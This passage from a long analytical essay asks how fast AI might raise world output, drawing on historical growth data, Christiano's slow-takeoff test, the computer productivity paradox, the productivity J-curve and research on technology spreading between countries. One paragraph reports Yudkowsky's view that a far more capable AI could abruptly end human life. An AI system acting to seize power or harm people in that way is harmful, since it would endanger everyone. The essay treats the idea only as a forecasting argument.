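Both models depend heavily on numbers that scholars have largely inferred. Roodman's starting value is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For dates before 1500 that Maddison did not cover, Roodman assumes income per person rose and fell with population. The series therefore shows a slight drop in income per person between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. Roodman takes error margins from a population database, which gives 25 percent either way for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Maddison's later volume of statistics, *The World Economy* (2003), acknowledges that the most comprehensive evidence before 1820 is for population.

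Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* makes the fullest case against relying on these figures. It examines the data behind a 1993 paper in which the economist Michael Kremer argued that growth speeds up in proportion to the size of the economy. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found almost no evidence that the industrial revolution continued an older trend, and concluded that a one-off jump fits the evidence at least as well. The 2023 revision of Maddison's data also supports this view. It shows pockets of earlier growth, but the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that the world economy started to accelerate only after 1820.

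A reply beneath Garfinkel's article accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. If the population estimate for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the apparent speed-up afterwards could disappear. But the reply argues that the better data since 1500 show growth rising over several centuries, which fits a continuous curve better than a few separate growth modes.

Roodman tested for errors by shifting the early figures all up and then all down. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050, so a bias in one direction would change little. The test does not cover errors that differ from one century to the next, the kind that could create or hide an acceleration.

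These objections don't change the fact that world growth rose enormously after 1700, so a rate of 3 percent is not a permanent feature of economies. But *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, finds that growth fell far behind the older trend during the twentieth century and has slowed over the last 50 years. Neither model explains that slowdown, so their dates are a poor basis for forecasting when AI might end it.

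### Christiano's test of a slow takeoff

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of whether an AI takeoff is slow that requires only output figures, and forecasters have since assigned probabilities to its outcome. A takeoff counts as slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. An eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. Even a slow takeoff would require output to grow by an average of 19 percent a year for four years, nearly four times the rate of the postwar boom.

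AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether history had ever broken this pattern. Using estimates based mostly on De Long's series, it looked for any doubling that took n years when no earlier doubling had taken 4n years or less. There were two:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
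- Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. This coincides with the beginning of farming.

The three centuries after 1300 came close to being another exception, but output had already doubled over an earlier period of 1,200 years. The industrial revolution passes the test easily because growth rose a great deal, but gradually enough for doublings of intermediate length to occur along the way. Both exceptions come from the least reliable part of the record, so they are weak evidence that a sudden jump has ever happened.

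The fastest doubling so far took a little over 14 years. Under the same rule, a doubling in about three and a half years, with none of intermediate length before it, would be the first break in the pattern for 5,000 years. A doubling in five years would be the fastest on record but would still fit the pattern.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejects Christiano's prediction (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects world output to stay on trend until a far more capable system arrives and abruptly ends human life. He thinks regulation and reluctance to adopt AI would keep weaker systems from spreading widely enough to double output first. By this argument, slow adoption makes a sudden takeoff more likely, because AI can improve a great deal before it affects GDP much.

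The discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes an example in which AI can do everything workers do, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when the two are equal, because the total then goes from 2 to 4, with human output set to 1. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of that level and the total was barely above 1. With ordinary growth in human output included, the total has already doubled over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow under the test.

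The result changes if AI output grows tenfold every year. A one-year doubling then begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do, and total output has grown by only about an eighth over the previous four years. In this simple case, the threshold for this change is roughly a threefold increase in AI output each year.

### The fastest national doublings

Individual countries have grown much faster than the world. In *The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023), the researcher Tamay Besiroglu cites the double-digit growth of China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as a reason not to dismiss very fast growth in future. The economist Matt Clancy agrees that these cases show there is some chance of this, but notes that economists do not usually attribute any of them to a sudden increase in available intelligence.

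The table gives approximate doubling times from annual growth rates in official national accounts.

| Country and period | Average growth per year | Doubling time | Main advantage | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guyana, 2021–23 | nearly 50% | under 2 years | new offshore oil | World Bank |
| United States, 1938–44 | 13% | 5.5 years | idle workers and plant, war orders | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
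| Singapore, 1966–72 | 13% | under 6 years | foreign methods and customers | World Bank |
| South Korea, 1967–74 | 11% | 6.5 years | foreign methods and customers | World Bank |
| China, 2003–10 | 11% | 6.5 years | foreign methods and customers | World Bank |

The three Asian economies could buy machines that other countries had already designed and sell much of their output to richer customers abroad. A world in which every country was at the technological frontier would have to invent its methods before using them, and would have no outside customers. AI might supply new methods quickly, but the Asian cases provide evidence about how fast an economy can expand once it has good methods, and little about how fast anyone can invent them.

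The United States had a different advantage in its idle workers and factories. Nearly a fifth of its workers were unemployed in 1938, but only about 1 percent were in 1944. The world economy in 2026 has no comparable reserve. Much of the extra American output was weapons, so household living standards did not double, and GDP fell by more than a tenth in 1946 after the military orders stopped.

Guyana has fewer than a million people, so one group of oilfields could transform its GDP. No oil find could be that large relative to the world economy. Even in Guyana, the lag from discovery to production was longer than the doubling time. ExxonMobil found the oil in 2015 and began production in December 2019, using a floating production vessel fitted out in a Singapore shipyard.

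These cases are more useful as evidence of how fast people can build. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in Michigan in the spring of 1941, was completing aircraft before the end of 1942, and by 1944 was producing about one an hour. Singapore's housing board built more than 50,000 flats in its first five years, from 1960 to 1965. China generated nearly twice as much electricity in 2009 as in 2003.

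China did this by investing more than 40 percent of its output, while the world as a whole invests about a quarter. It also bought equipment and raw materials from abroad, which would be harder if every country tried to expand at once. With those advantages, a country of 1.3 billion people could build the factories, homes and power stations needed to double its output in six or seven years. Christiano's slow takeoff would require the whole world to double its output in four years, which no large economy has come close to doing.

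## Computers and the productivity paradox, 1971 to 2010

Manufacturers delivered the first commercial computers in 1951, but for two decades computers were large machines that specialists ran in air-conditioned rooms. In 1971 Intel began selling the microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) recounts that by the 1990s computers were on the desks of secretaries and shipping clerks, and manufacturers were putting microprocessors into products from cars to greeting cards.

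American productivity growth had meanwhile almost stopped. David puts TFP growth at about 1.4 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 and at 0.04 percent between 1966 and 1989. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this the productivity paradox, and it deepened for several years. Output per hour grew by only 0.83 percent a year in 1988–96, 2.25 percentage points slower than in 1950–72.

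A few economists argued that information technology had caused the slowdown, because firms that adopted it in the 1970s took a long time to learn to use it effectively. Others doubted that the learning costs were large enough to explain it, and David dates the slowdown from 1966, before the microprocessor existed. Most economists were puzzled that such heavy spending on computers had done so little to reverse the slowdown.

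### Three explanations from the 1990s

Some economists attributed the productivity slowdown to measurement error. Service firms such as banks and insurers were among the main users of computers, and their output is hard to measure. David adds that a new technology leads to new products faster than price indexes can account for them. But a constant error lowers measured growth equally in every period, so the error could explain a slowdown only if it was growing. To explain all of this slowdown, it had to grow by more than two percentage points a year.

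Oliner and Sichel (1994) thought the puzzle "more apparent than real", because American businesses owned too few computers for hardware to add much to growth. In Sichel's later figures for 1987–93, which David reports, the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year, but income from hardware was only 0.9 percent of national income. Software grew by 15 percent a year, and its share of income was 0.7 percent. Multiplying each growth rate by its income share gives a combined contribution to growth of about 0.26 percentage points a year.

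Economists calculate the income shares because no company reports what its computers earn. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, use the example of a personal computer in 1997. Any equipment had to return about 4 percent a year after costs. A personal computer depreciated by about 30 percent a year, and the price of computers fell by another 34 percent relative to other prices. A $1,000 machine therefore had to earn about $680 a year to be worth owning, and growth accounting assumes that it did. If firms were wasting money on computers, the method would still count a normal contribution from the machines, and the waste would appear as lower TFP.

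For this reason David did not accept that the small stock of computers resolved the paradox. It explained why computers had added little as capital, but not why TFP growth had collapsed. He preferred a third explanation, drawn from the history of the electric dynamo, that firms first had to build new skills, organisations and habits around the technology, which would take decades. Firms would also spend some of their early investment on methods they later abandoned.

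The evidence was mixed on whether the gains from computers came late because firms had to reorganise first. Studies of individual firms found that computers raised productivity more after several years, once firms had changed how they worked. But a study of whole industries between 1974 and 1991 detected no effect of computer investment on their TFP growth. In January 2000 David still described himself as a cautious optimist who was waiting for productivity to recover.

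### The acceleration after 1995

Productivity growth had already begun to recover by then. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 2.75 percent a year between the end of 1995 and the end of 1999, nearly double the average of the previous 25 years. Businesses more than quadrupled their yearly investment in computers over those four years, adjusted for quality and prices. Official methods for measuring consumer prices had changed, but Oliner and Sichel applied the new methods to earlier years too, so the change did not create the acceleration.

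They had argued in 1994 that nobody should have expected much from computers. Six years later, using essentially the same method, they concluded that information technology, meaning computer hardware, software and communication equipment, was largely responsible for the recovery. The San Francisco Fed (2001) summarised their estimates of why productivity growth was 1.04 points a year higher in 1996–99 than in 1991–95:

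- greater use of information technology added 0.45 points;
- more efficient production of the technology added 0.37 points;
- more efficient production of everything else added 0.30 points;
- other factors subtracted 0.10 points.

The first two items make up about four-fifths of the total. Oliner and Sichel put the share at two-thirds in their summary, apparently because they leave out semiconductors that did not go into computers.

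Byrne, Oliner and Sichel later extended the estimates to 2012 in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). The figures are in percentage points a year and cover American business outside farming.

| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| From using information technology | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| From producing it more efficiently | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
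| Total from information technology | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| From TFP growth in other industries | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Information technology directly accounts for 0.73 points of the 1.50-point acceleration after 1995, and TFP growth in the rest of the economy accounts for the remaining 0.77 points. If that TFP growth came from firms using computers to reorganise, computers may have caused nearly all of the acceleration, but if it had other causes, they caused about half.

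The industries that made the technology contributed far more to productivity growth than their size would suggest. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) reports that semiconductor makers' TFP grew 49 percent a year in 1996–2000. They produced only 0.9 percent of output, but multiplying the two figures gives a contribution of 0.44 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the whole economy. Before 1990, their TFP grew 31 percent a year and their share of output was 0.3 percent, so their contribution was less than a quarter as large.

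Outside these industries, wholesale trade, retailing and securities dealing made some of the largest gains. Large retailers used bar codes and electronic links to suppliers to move more goods through bigger stores and warehouses with fewer hours of work. Crafts reports that labour productivity growth came disproportionately from industries that used information technology heavily. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (Stiroh, 2001) reports that economists were coming to agree that both making and using the technology had contributed substantially.

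The economist Robert Gordon was more sceptical, arguing that much of the improvement among users of the technology came from an unusually strong boom. In a boom, firms work their staff and machines harder, which raises measured productivity for a while. Later data weaken this argument, because output per hour kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession, and Byrne and colleagues estimate that changes in how hard firms worked their staff and equipment slightly reduced productivity growth in 1995–2004.

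American output per hour grew fast enough between 1995 and 2004 to double in about 23 years. Without the contribution of information technology, doubling would have taken about 44 years. The faster growth lasted only nine years, during which output per hour rose by about a third.

### The slowdown after 2004

American productivity growth fell by half after 2004. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculate that GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate.

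Byrne and colleagues estimate that the decline almost exactly reversed the earlier acceleration. Information technology's contribution to annual growth fell by 0.86 percentage points and the contribution of TFP growth in other industries fell by 0.84, with small offsetting changes elsewhere. Information technology still accounted for more than a third of the growth in output per hour, but its contribution was slightly smaller than before 1995.

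Gordon concluded that the information technology revolution had mostly run its course after raising growth for about a decade. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the easier innovations of every kind were running out. Others blamed the 2008 financial crisis, which discouraged investment, although the slowdown had begun several years earlier. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study the economics of digital technology, expected much larger effects to come.

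Byrne and colleagues also thought that the revolution was not over, mainly because semiconductors were still improving quickly. Their preliminary research suggested that official price indexes missed much of the fall in chip prices. The indexes showed prices falling much more slowly than before, which would have meant slower technical progress. They projected productivity growth of about 1.8 percent a year, or 2.5 percent if progress in information technology sped up and spread to other industries. Even the higher figure was well below the 1995–2004 rate.

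The slowdown extended beyond the United States. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Many of these countries had gained little from computers in the preceding decade, so the end of a computer boom cannot fully explain their slowdowns.

### Why Europe gained less

European firms could buy the same computers as American firms, yet productivity growth in Western Europe as a whole did not accelerate comparably after 1995. Part of the reason is that almost half of the American gain from information technology came from producing it, and Europe produced much less. European productivity had also grown quickly in the 1980s, partly by catching up with the United States, and Europe had less catching up left to do. And in countries such as Britain, which did not adjust computer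 prices for quality, official figures understated how much computing power firms were buying.

American firms may also have done more to reorganise around computers. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, look for signs of this in the share prices of listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. They estimate how much a company's market value rises with each dollar of software, research or other assets it owns. If it rises by two dollars for each dollar of software, they infer that the company also spent about a dollar on training, new procedures and other things that its accounts do not record as assets.

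In the United States, unrecorded spending of this kind made official TFP growth too low by up to 1.4 percentage points a year for software alone, and by 1.6 points in 2019 when research and organisational spending are included. In Britain and Germany, the error from software stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period. Bounfour and colleagues conclude that firms in continental Europe and Japan were more reluctant to take on costly reorganisation and relied on software that American firms had developed.

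This fits the explanation that Europe bought the computers but reorganised work less to use them. However, the data cover 2006–20, after the American acceleration had ended. The results for France and Japan are also uncertain, because investors there appeared to value software at less than it cost, which Bounfour and colleagues treat as a statistical anomaly. High American share prices may partly reflect the market power of a few large technology companies rather than spending on reorganisation. Recorded investment does not explain the difference either. France invests 16 percent of its value added in research, software and similar assets, almost the same as the United States, and Germany invests 10.7 percent, yet neither shows a large correction.

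### Steam, electricity and computers compared

Crafts's 2001 paper applies the same growth accounting to all three technologies, each in the leading economy of its time. The table combines his estimates with the event writers usually treat as each technology's start.

| | Steam, Britain | Electricity, United States | Information technology, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting event | Watt's patent, 1769 | first sale of electricity by Edison, 1882 | microprocessor, 1971 |
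| Period of largest contribution | 1830–60 | 1919–29 | 1996–2000 |
| Years from starting event to that period | 61–91 | 37–47 | 25–29 |
| Largest contribution (percentage points a year) | 0.26 | 0.98 | 1.86 |
| Share of growth in output per person | 24% | 47% | 56% |

Crafts later raised his estimate for steam to 0.41 points and moved its peak to 1850–70, which makes steam's effect slightly larger and slower to arrive but leaves the order unchanged.

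The ranking of electricity and computers is less secure. About 0.7 of electricity's 0.98 points are spillovers, which Crafts takes from David and Wright's comparison of industries that had adopted individual motors to different extents. Without them, electricity added only about 0.3 points a year even in the 1920s. The figure for information technology includes no spillovers, because nobody had managed to measure them. Two other differences raise the computer figure relative to electricity's. American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality, while no such adjustment exists for electric motors or steam engines, and the estimate for the late 1990s covers only the five best years. Byrne and colleagues' average for 1995–2004 is 1.50 points, and a study by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, which defined income more broadly, put the total for 1995–98 at 1.07. Even that is slightly above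 electricity's 0.98.

The trend toward shorter lags in the table depends heavily on starting computers in 1971. Counting from the first commercial computers in 1951, which is closer to how the table treats electricity, the lag to the largest contribution is 45 to 49 years, about the same as electricity's or slightly longer. The microprocessor came two decades after those first computers, much as Tesla's 1888 motor came after the first power stations.

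Crafts's claim that computers were fast is better supported by what they added to growth before their peak. Information technology contributed 0.69 points a year to American growth in 1974–90, the period in which Solow could not see it. Steam contributed less than that in every period, and electricity averaged 0.56 points over 1899–1929. Removing the effect of quality-adjusted prices would lower the computer figure to about 0.5, still well above steam and similar to electricity. Many early studies missed part of the contribution because they counted only hardware, which contributed 0.46 points.

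Crafts therefore asks why economists had expected more so soon from equipment that was still a small part of the capital stock. On this reading, Solow's remark reflected high expectations more than a slow technology. Crafts thinks the only real puzzle was the apparent absence of spillovers like those electricity had brought to factories in the 1920s.

### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) turned the argument about delayed reorganisation into a model of measurement error. Their example is a company that wants customers to order online. Employees spend months writing software, changing procedures and teaching customers to use the new system. This work creates something valuable, but much of it never appears in the accounts as an investment. National statistics record the employees' hours and the drop in ordinary sales, so the company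 seems to have become less productive.

Once the system works, the company sells more with the same recorded staff and equipment. The extra sales come partly from software skills and procedures that it paid for earlier, but statisticians have no record of these assets, so they attribute the extra sales to total factor productivity (TFP). Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error over time looks roughly like the letter J.

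For a whole economy, the error in measured TFP growth is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here, s is the share of output that firms invest in the new technology, and m is the total value of that investment per dollar recorded. If firms spend two unrecorded dollars on training and reorganisation for every recorded dollar they spend on computers, m is 3. The full equation sums this error across all types of capital.

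The final bracket determines the direction of the error. Measured growth is too low when investment is growing faster than the existing stock of capital, because firms are creating more unrecorded assets than they are using. It is too high when investment slows and firms are mainly using assets they built earlier. The error in the growth rate disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate, even if firms still spend heavily on things the statistics miss.

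Suppose m is 3, firms invest 2 percent of output in computers, and true TFP growth is always 1 percent a year.

| Stage | Growth of investment | Growth of capital | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid build-up | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Investment slows | 5% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Steady growth | 5% | 5% | 1.0% |

The error in the first row is 2 × 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.6 percentage points. An economist looking only at the last column would see a slump followed by a boom, though true TFP growth never changed.

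To estimate m, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the same share-price method that Bounfour's team later applied to five countries. Each dollar of accumulated research spending is associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value, depending on the calculation. For computers, they cite an earlier estimate of $11.80 of market value per dollar of recorded capital, but its standard error is about $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. The method also requires investors to value companies correctly, a strong assumption for a period that includes the technology share bubble of the late 1990s.

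The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that correcting for computer hardware and software would raise the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. Most of the continuing effect came from software. The correction for research spending was small because firms had been investing in research at a fairly steady rate for decades. A 15.9 percent gap is large for a measurement error, but it equals less than five years of growth at 3.1 percent a year and built up over a much longer time.

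The upswing of the J fits the years after 2000 better than the whole of 1995–2004, because the equation does not support an upswing in the late 1990s. In Crafts's figures, the stock of computer hardware grew by 17.5 percent a year in 1991–95 and 35.9 percent a year in 1996–2000, and growth of software and communication equipment sped up as well. A capital stock's growth can rise like this only if investment is growing faster than the stock. Measured TFP growth should therefore have been too low during the boom, and the true acceleration was larger than the official one. After 2000, firms cut their spending on equipment but productivity went on rising.

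Correcting for unrecorded investment does not remove the slowdown after 2004 either. According to Bounfour and colleagues, the largest error that the original J-curve study found for software after 2006 was 0.7 percentage points a year, while growth in output per hour had fallen by 1.5 points. The correction could explain even half of the decline only if it were close to zero before 2004, which is unlikely given the rapid investment of the late 1990s.

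The J-curve is harder still to use for prediction. The model predicts weak productivity growth alongside heavy spending on a new technology before a boom, but the same pattern occurs when the technology has little effect. In that case, the training and reorganisation produce nothing of lasting value, and the low productivity figures are accurate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this possibility and attribute it to Gordon. High share prices cannot show which case applies, because they reflect investors' guesses about the technology's future effects.

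The J-curve model cannot predict when a boom will come or how much a technology will eventually add to output, because it doesn't specify how long the dip lasts and, under its assumptions, the unrecorded assets are worth only what they cost. If Solow's critics had used it in 1987 to predict an acceleration, they would have been right within ten years, but the same prediction made in 2005 would still not have come true by 2019.

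## How long technologies take to spread between countries

Western Europe gained less from computers than the United States did, even though its firms could buy the same machines. Most other countries began using computers later and bought far fewer of them. For AI to double world output, its effects must reach most of the world economy or be very large in the part they reach. Slow spread between countries can therefore add to the delay within the leading economy.

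### Reading arrival dates from usage figures

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. They estimate that technologies arrived in a country an average of 45 years after invention, and that newer ones arrived sooner. Few governments recorded when someone first used a telephone or a tractor, so they estimated arrival dates from later counts of how many there were. They also estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

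The method relies on the shape of usage curves. Use of a new technology typically grows very fast at first and then slows towards a steady rate. In simplified form, the equation is:

log of use = country's level + steady trend + effect of income + b × ln(years since arrival)

The last term raises the growth rate by b divided by the number of years since arrival. This extra growth halves between the fifth year and the tenth, and halves again by the twentieth. If telephone use in a country is growing quickly but that growth is slowing sharply, telephones probably arrived there recently. A late arrival shifts the curve to the right. Economists measure the lag from the invention to the estimated arrival.

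This method works only if the records cover the early, curved part of the path. Once growth has settled, a country that started 60 years ago looks much like one that started 80 years ago. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, discarded 35 percent of their estimates, which were either too imprecise or put a technology's arrival well before its invention. The method also assumes that a technology's curve bends in the same way in every country. When they relaxed this assumption, they could not reject it for 94 percent of country-technology pairs.

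The 45-year average includes rich countries and counts from a technology's invention, so it does not measure the delay between rich and poor countries. A technology also arrives in a country long before it has its largest effect on growth. Later estimates put the average arrival of electricity at 49 years after 1882, or about 1931. By then the American productivity surge of the 1920s was over, and the average country was only starting to use electricity.

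### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Mestieri separate the date a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it. Intensity covers how many producers use the technology and how much of it each one uses. Low intensity shifts a country's adoption curve down instead of to the right, so the country may never reach the same level of use as other countries.

They applied the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag from invention to arrival was 42 years. After allowing for differences in income, intensity outside the West averaged 47 percent of the Western level. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that in the raw figures, use of a typical technology varies about five times as much between countries as income per person does.

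Over 200 years, arrival lags fell faster outside the West than within it, so new technologies reached poorer countries sooner after richer ones. But the gap in intensity of use was wider for newer technologies than for older ones. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a growth model, it reproduced about three-quarters of this increase. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

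They don't try to establish why intensity is low. Possible reasons include taxes, restrictions secured by interest groups, scarce credit and missing complements, such as roads for cars.

### The 2026 estimates

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extend this work to mobile networks, wind and solar power and electric cars. Their paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. They find an average lag of 41 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. According to their abstract, the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. They estimate that technologies are used 53 percent as intensively in developing economies as in rich countries.

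| Technology and invention date used | Average years to arrival | Average intensity of use (rich countries = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-spinning spindles, 1779 | 117 | 86 |
| Rail freight, 1825 | 75 | 74 |
| Telephone, 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity, 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Cars, 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Solar power, 1954 | 56 | 81 |
| Personal computers, 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Electric cars, 1973 | 37 | 76 |
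| Internet, 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 3G mobile networks, 2001 | 7 | 98 |
| 4G mobile networks, 2009 | 2 | 135 |

The 53 percent probably understates the gap because it appears to average all 1,275 usable estimates, including 347 for the rich countries that serve as the benchmark. The paper's separate calculation for developing economies alone gives 44 percent.

The 15-year figure does not match the paper's results either. Only two of the technologies were invented after 2000, and their average lags are seven and two years. The 13 technologies invented since 1950 have an average lag of about 17 years, so the abstract may give the wrong starting date for the later group.

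### How much of the fall is real

The choice of technologies and the way they are dated exaggerate the recent fall in lags. All three technologies invented after 1990 are generations of mobile network, which operators could build partly on the sites, licences and customers they already had. Fink and colleagues date these networks from their commercial launch, but date solar power from a laboratory cell and electric cars from a General Motors prototype. The lags for mobile networks therefore leave out the years of development that the other lags include.

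For mobile networks, the data count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. The 4G intensity of 135 percent is therefore weak evidence of how much people in developing economies use the network. Coverage by the newest generation, 5G, is also far from equal. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) puts 5G access in 2023 at 12 percent of Africans and 74 percent of Europeans.

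Many of the recent estimates are weak. The 2G data begin in 2000, nine years after the launch, and Fink and colleagues had to discard 87 of the 110 country estimates. For electric cars, the average estimated arrival is 2010, the first year of the data. The electric car data cover only 26 countries, so countries where electric cars have yet to arrive cannot raise the average. A short observation period also limits how long a measured lag can be. Because the data end in 2023, no country could show a lag of more than 14 years for 4G, while a country could take a century to adopt electricity and still appear in the average. This limit probably matters less for mobile networks, which most people could already reach by 2023, than for electric cars.

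The longer decline does not depend on mobile networks. Comin and Mestieri found it in data whose latest technology is the internet, and Fink and colleagues also ran a regression on technologies invented before 1990. That regression implies that a technology invented in 1820 typically reached developing economies 47 years after rich ones, compared with 15 years for one invented in 1900 and three years for one invented in 1980.

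AI seems unlikely to take long to reach new countries. WIPO reports that generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release, because it ran on devices and connections that people already had. However, use still rises with national income, and the internet's history shows how long such differences can last. The internet took an average of six years to arrive, but its intensity of use averages less than half the level in rich countries. The blog post *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) describes 4G as having spread globally in two years, but this is only the average time it took to arrive.

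Robots and other machines that do physical work may spread more like earlier equipment than like chatbots. WIPO cites International Energy Agency figures on how long energy technologies took to go from prototype to 1 percent of the market in the first country to reach that share. LED lights took 20 years in Britain, solar panels 54 in Germany, and a method of making iron without a blast furnace 70 in the United States. These delays come before most of the spread to other countries.

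### What a doubling in one country adds

Growth in one part of the world raises world output only in proportion to that part's share of it. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about a quarter of world output, all rich countries about 60 percent, and rich countries plus China nearly 80 percent. At purchasing power parity, these shares are about 15, 40 and 60 percent.

| Where output doubles | Rise in world output, market exchange rates | Rise in world output, purchasing power parity | Multiple of current output needed there to double world output, market exchange rates |
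|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 15% | 5 |
| All rich countries | 60% | 40% | 2.7 |
| Rich countries and China | nearly 80% | 60% | 2.3 |

If output doubled in every rich country but stayed the same everywhere else, world output would not double.

The gap in time is smaller than these figures suggest, because a fast-growing country's share of world output rises. Suppose American output grows by 15 percent a year and everyone else's by 3 percent. American output doubles in five years and world output in just under ten, by which time the United States produces half of it. If all rich countries grow by 15 percent a year, world output doubles in about six and a half years.

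### Following the frontier at a fixed lag

In August 2026 Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants to promote growth in poorer countries, published *Catch-up growth after AI*, which models what happens when such countries adopt AI later. The model represents production as a long list of tasks.

1. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply than a worker.
2. The cost of doing tasks by machine falls at the same steady rate everywhere.
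3. Poorer countries have lower wages, and machines there cost more to finance, power and maintain. Each task therefore passes the point at which automation pays some years later.

The number of years depends on how quickly costs fall and how large the country's disadvantage is:

lag = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(country's cost disadvantage)

If machine costs halve every three years and one country's ratio of machine costs to labour costs is ten times as high as another's, it lags the other by about ten years. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), Latham-Proença's post explaining the model, gives the example of a robot that replaces one worker and costs $50,000 a year to own and run. The robot saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. The real disadvantage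 is smaller than the wage gap, because workers in poorer countries also tend to produce less.

Latham-Proença also uses a ten-year lag in the main scenario, based partly on Comin and Mestieri's estimates. The slowest tenth of countries received personal computers and the internet about six years after the fastest tenth, and mobile phones about eight years after. Latham-Proença adds a few years for lower intensity of use and considers lags of 15 or 20 years quite possible.

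In this scenario, the frontier is the rich countries and China. Growth in their income per person rises from 2 percent a year to 18 percent over 15 years, as machines take over all the tasks that people now do. The other 5.4 billion people have an average income of $4,200 a year and produce about a fifth of the world's $110 trillion of output. Their growth gets the same boost ten years later, on top of the ordinary 2.5 percent a year.

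Latham-Proença calculates incomes in poorer countries, not world output, but the same equations give a doubling time for the world. The figures below assume a constant population and count from the start of the automation wave at the frontier, which could come years after a capability milestone.

| Who is at the frontier | Frontier's share of world output | Years until world output doubles |
|---|---|---|
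| Every country, with no lag | 100% | 11.1 |
| Rich countries and China, market exchange rates | 80% | 11.7 |
| Rich countries and China, purchasing power parity | 60% | 12.4 |
| United States only | 25% | 14.7 |

At market exchange rates, a ten-year lag in the poorer countries delays the doubling of world output by only about seven months. The doubling time would hardly change even if AI never reached these countries, because with a ten-year lag they have received almost none of the boost by the time world output doubles. If machines take over only half of the remaining tasks, frontier growth peaks at 7.7 percent a year and world output doubles in a little under 16 years, about one year of which is due to the lag.

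The doubling time depends more on whether growth speeds up in the large, rich economies at the same time. Latham-Proença treats them as a single frontier, but Western Europe's experience with computers suggests that rich countries can adopt the same technology and get quite different results. If all other countries followed the United States ten years later, world output would take about three and a half years longer to double than with no lag.

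World output could therefore double with little effect on most people's incomes. In the main scenario, average income in the poorer countries has risen by about a third when output doubles, almost all of it from ordinary growth. The gap keeps widening until year 25, when their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag.

Faster progress would shorten both the boom and the lag. If machine costs halved every year instead of every three years, a country with a tenfold disadvantage would be a little over three years behind. Latham-Proença therefore thinks it is hard to reconcile the model with a very fast takeoff at the frontier and a very long lag elsewhere.

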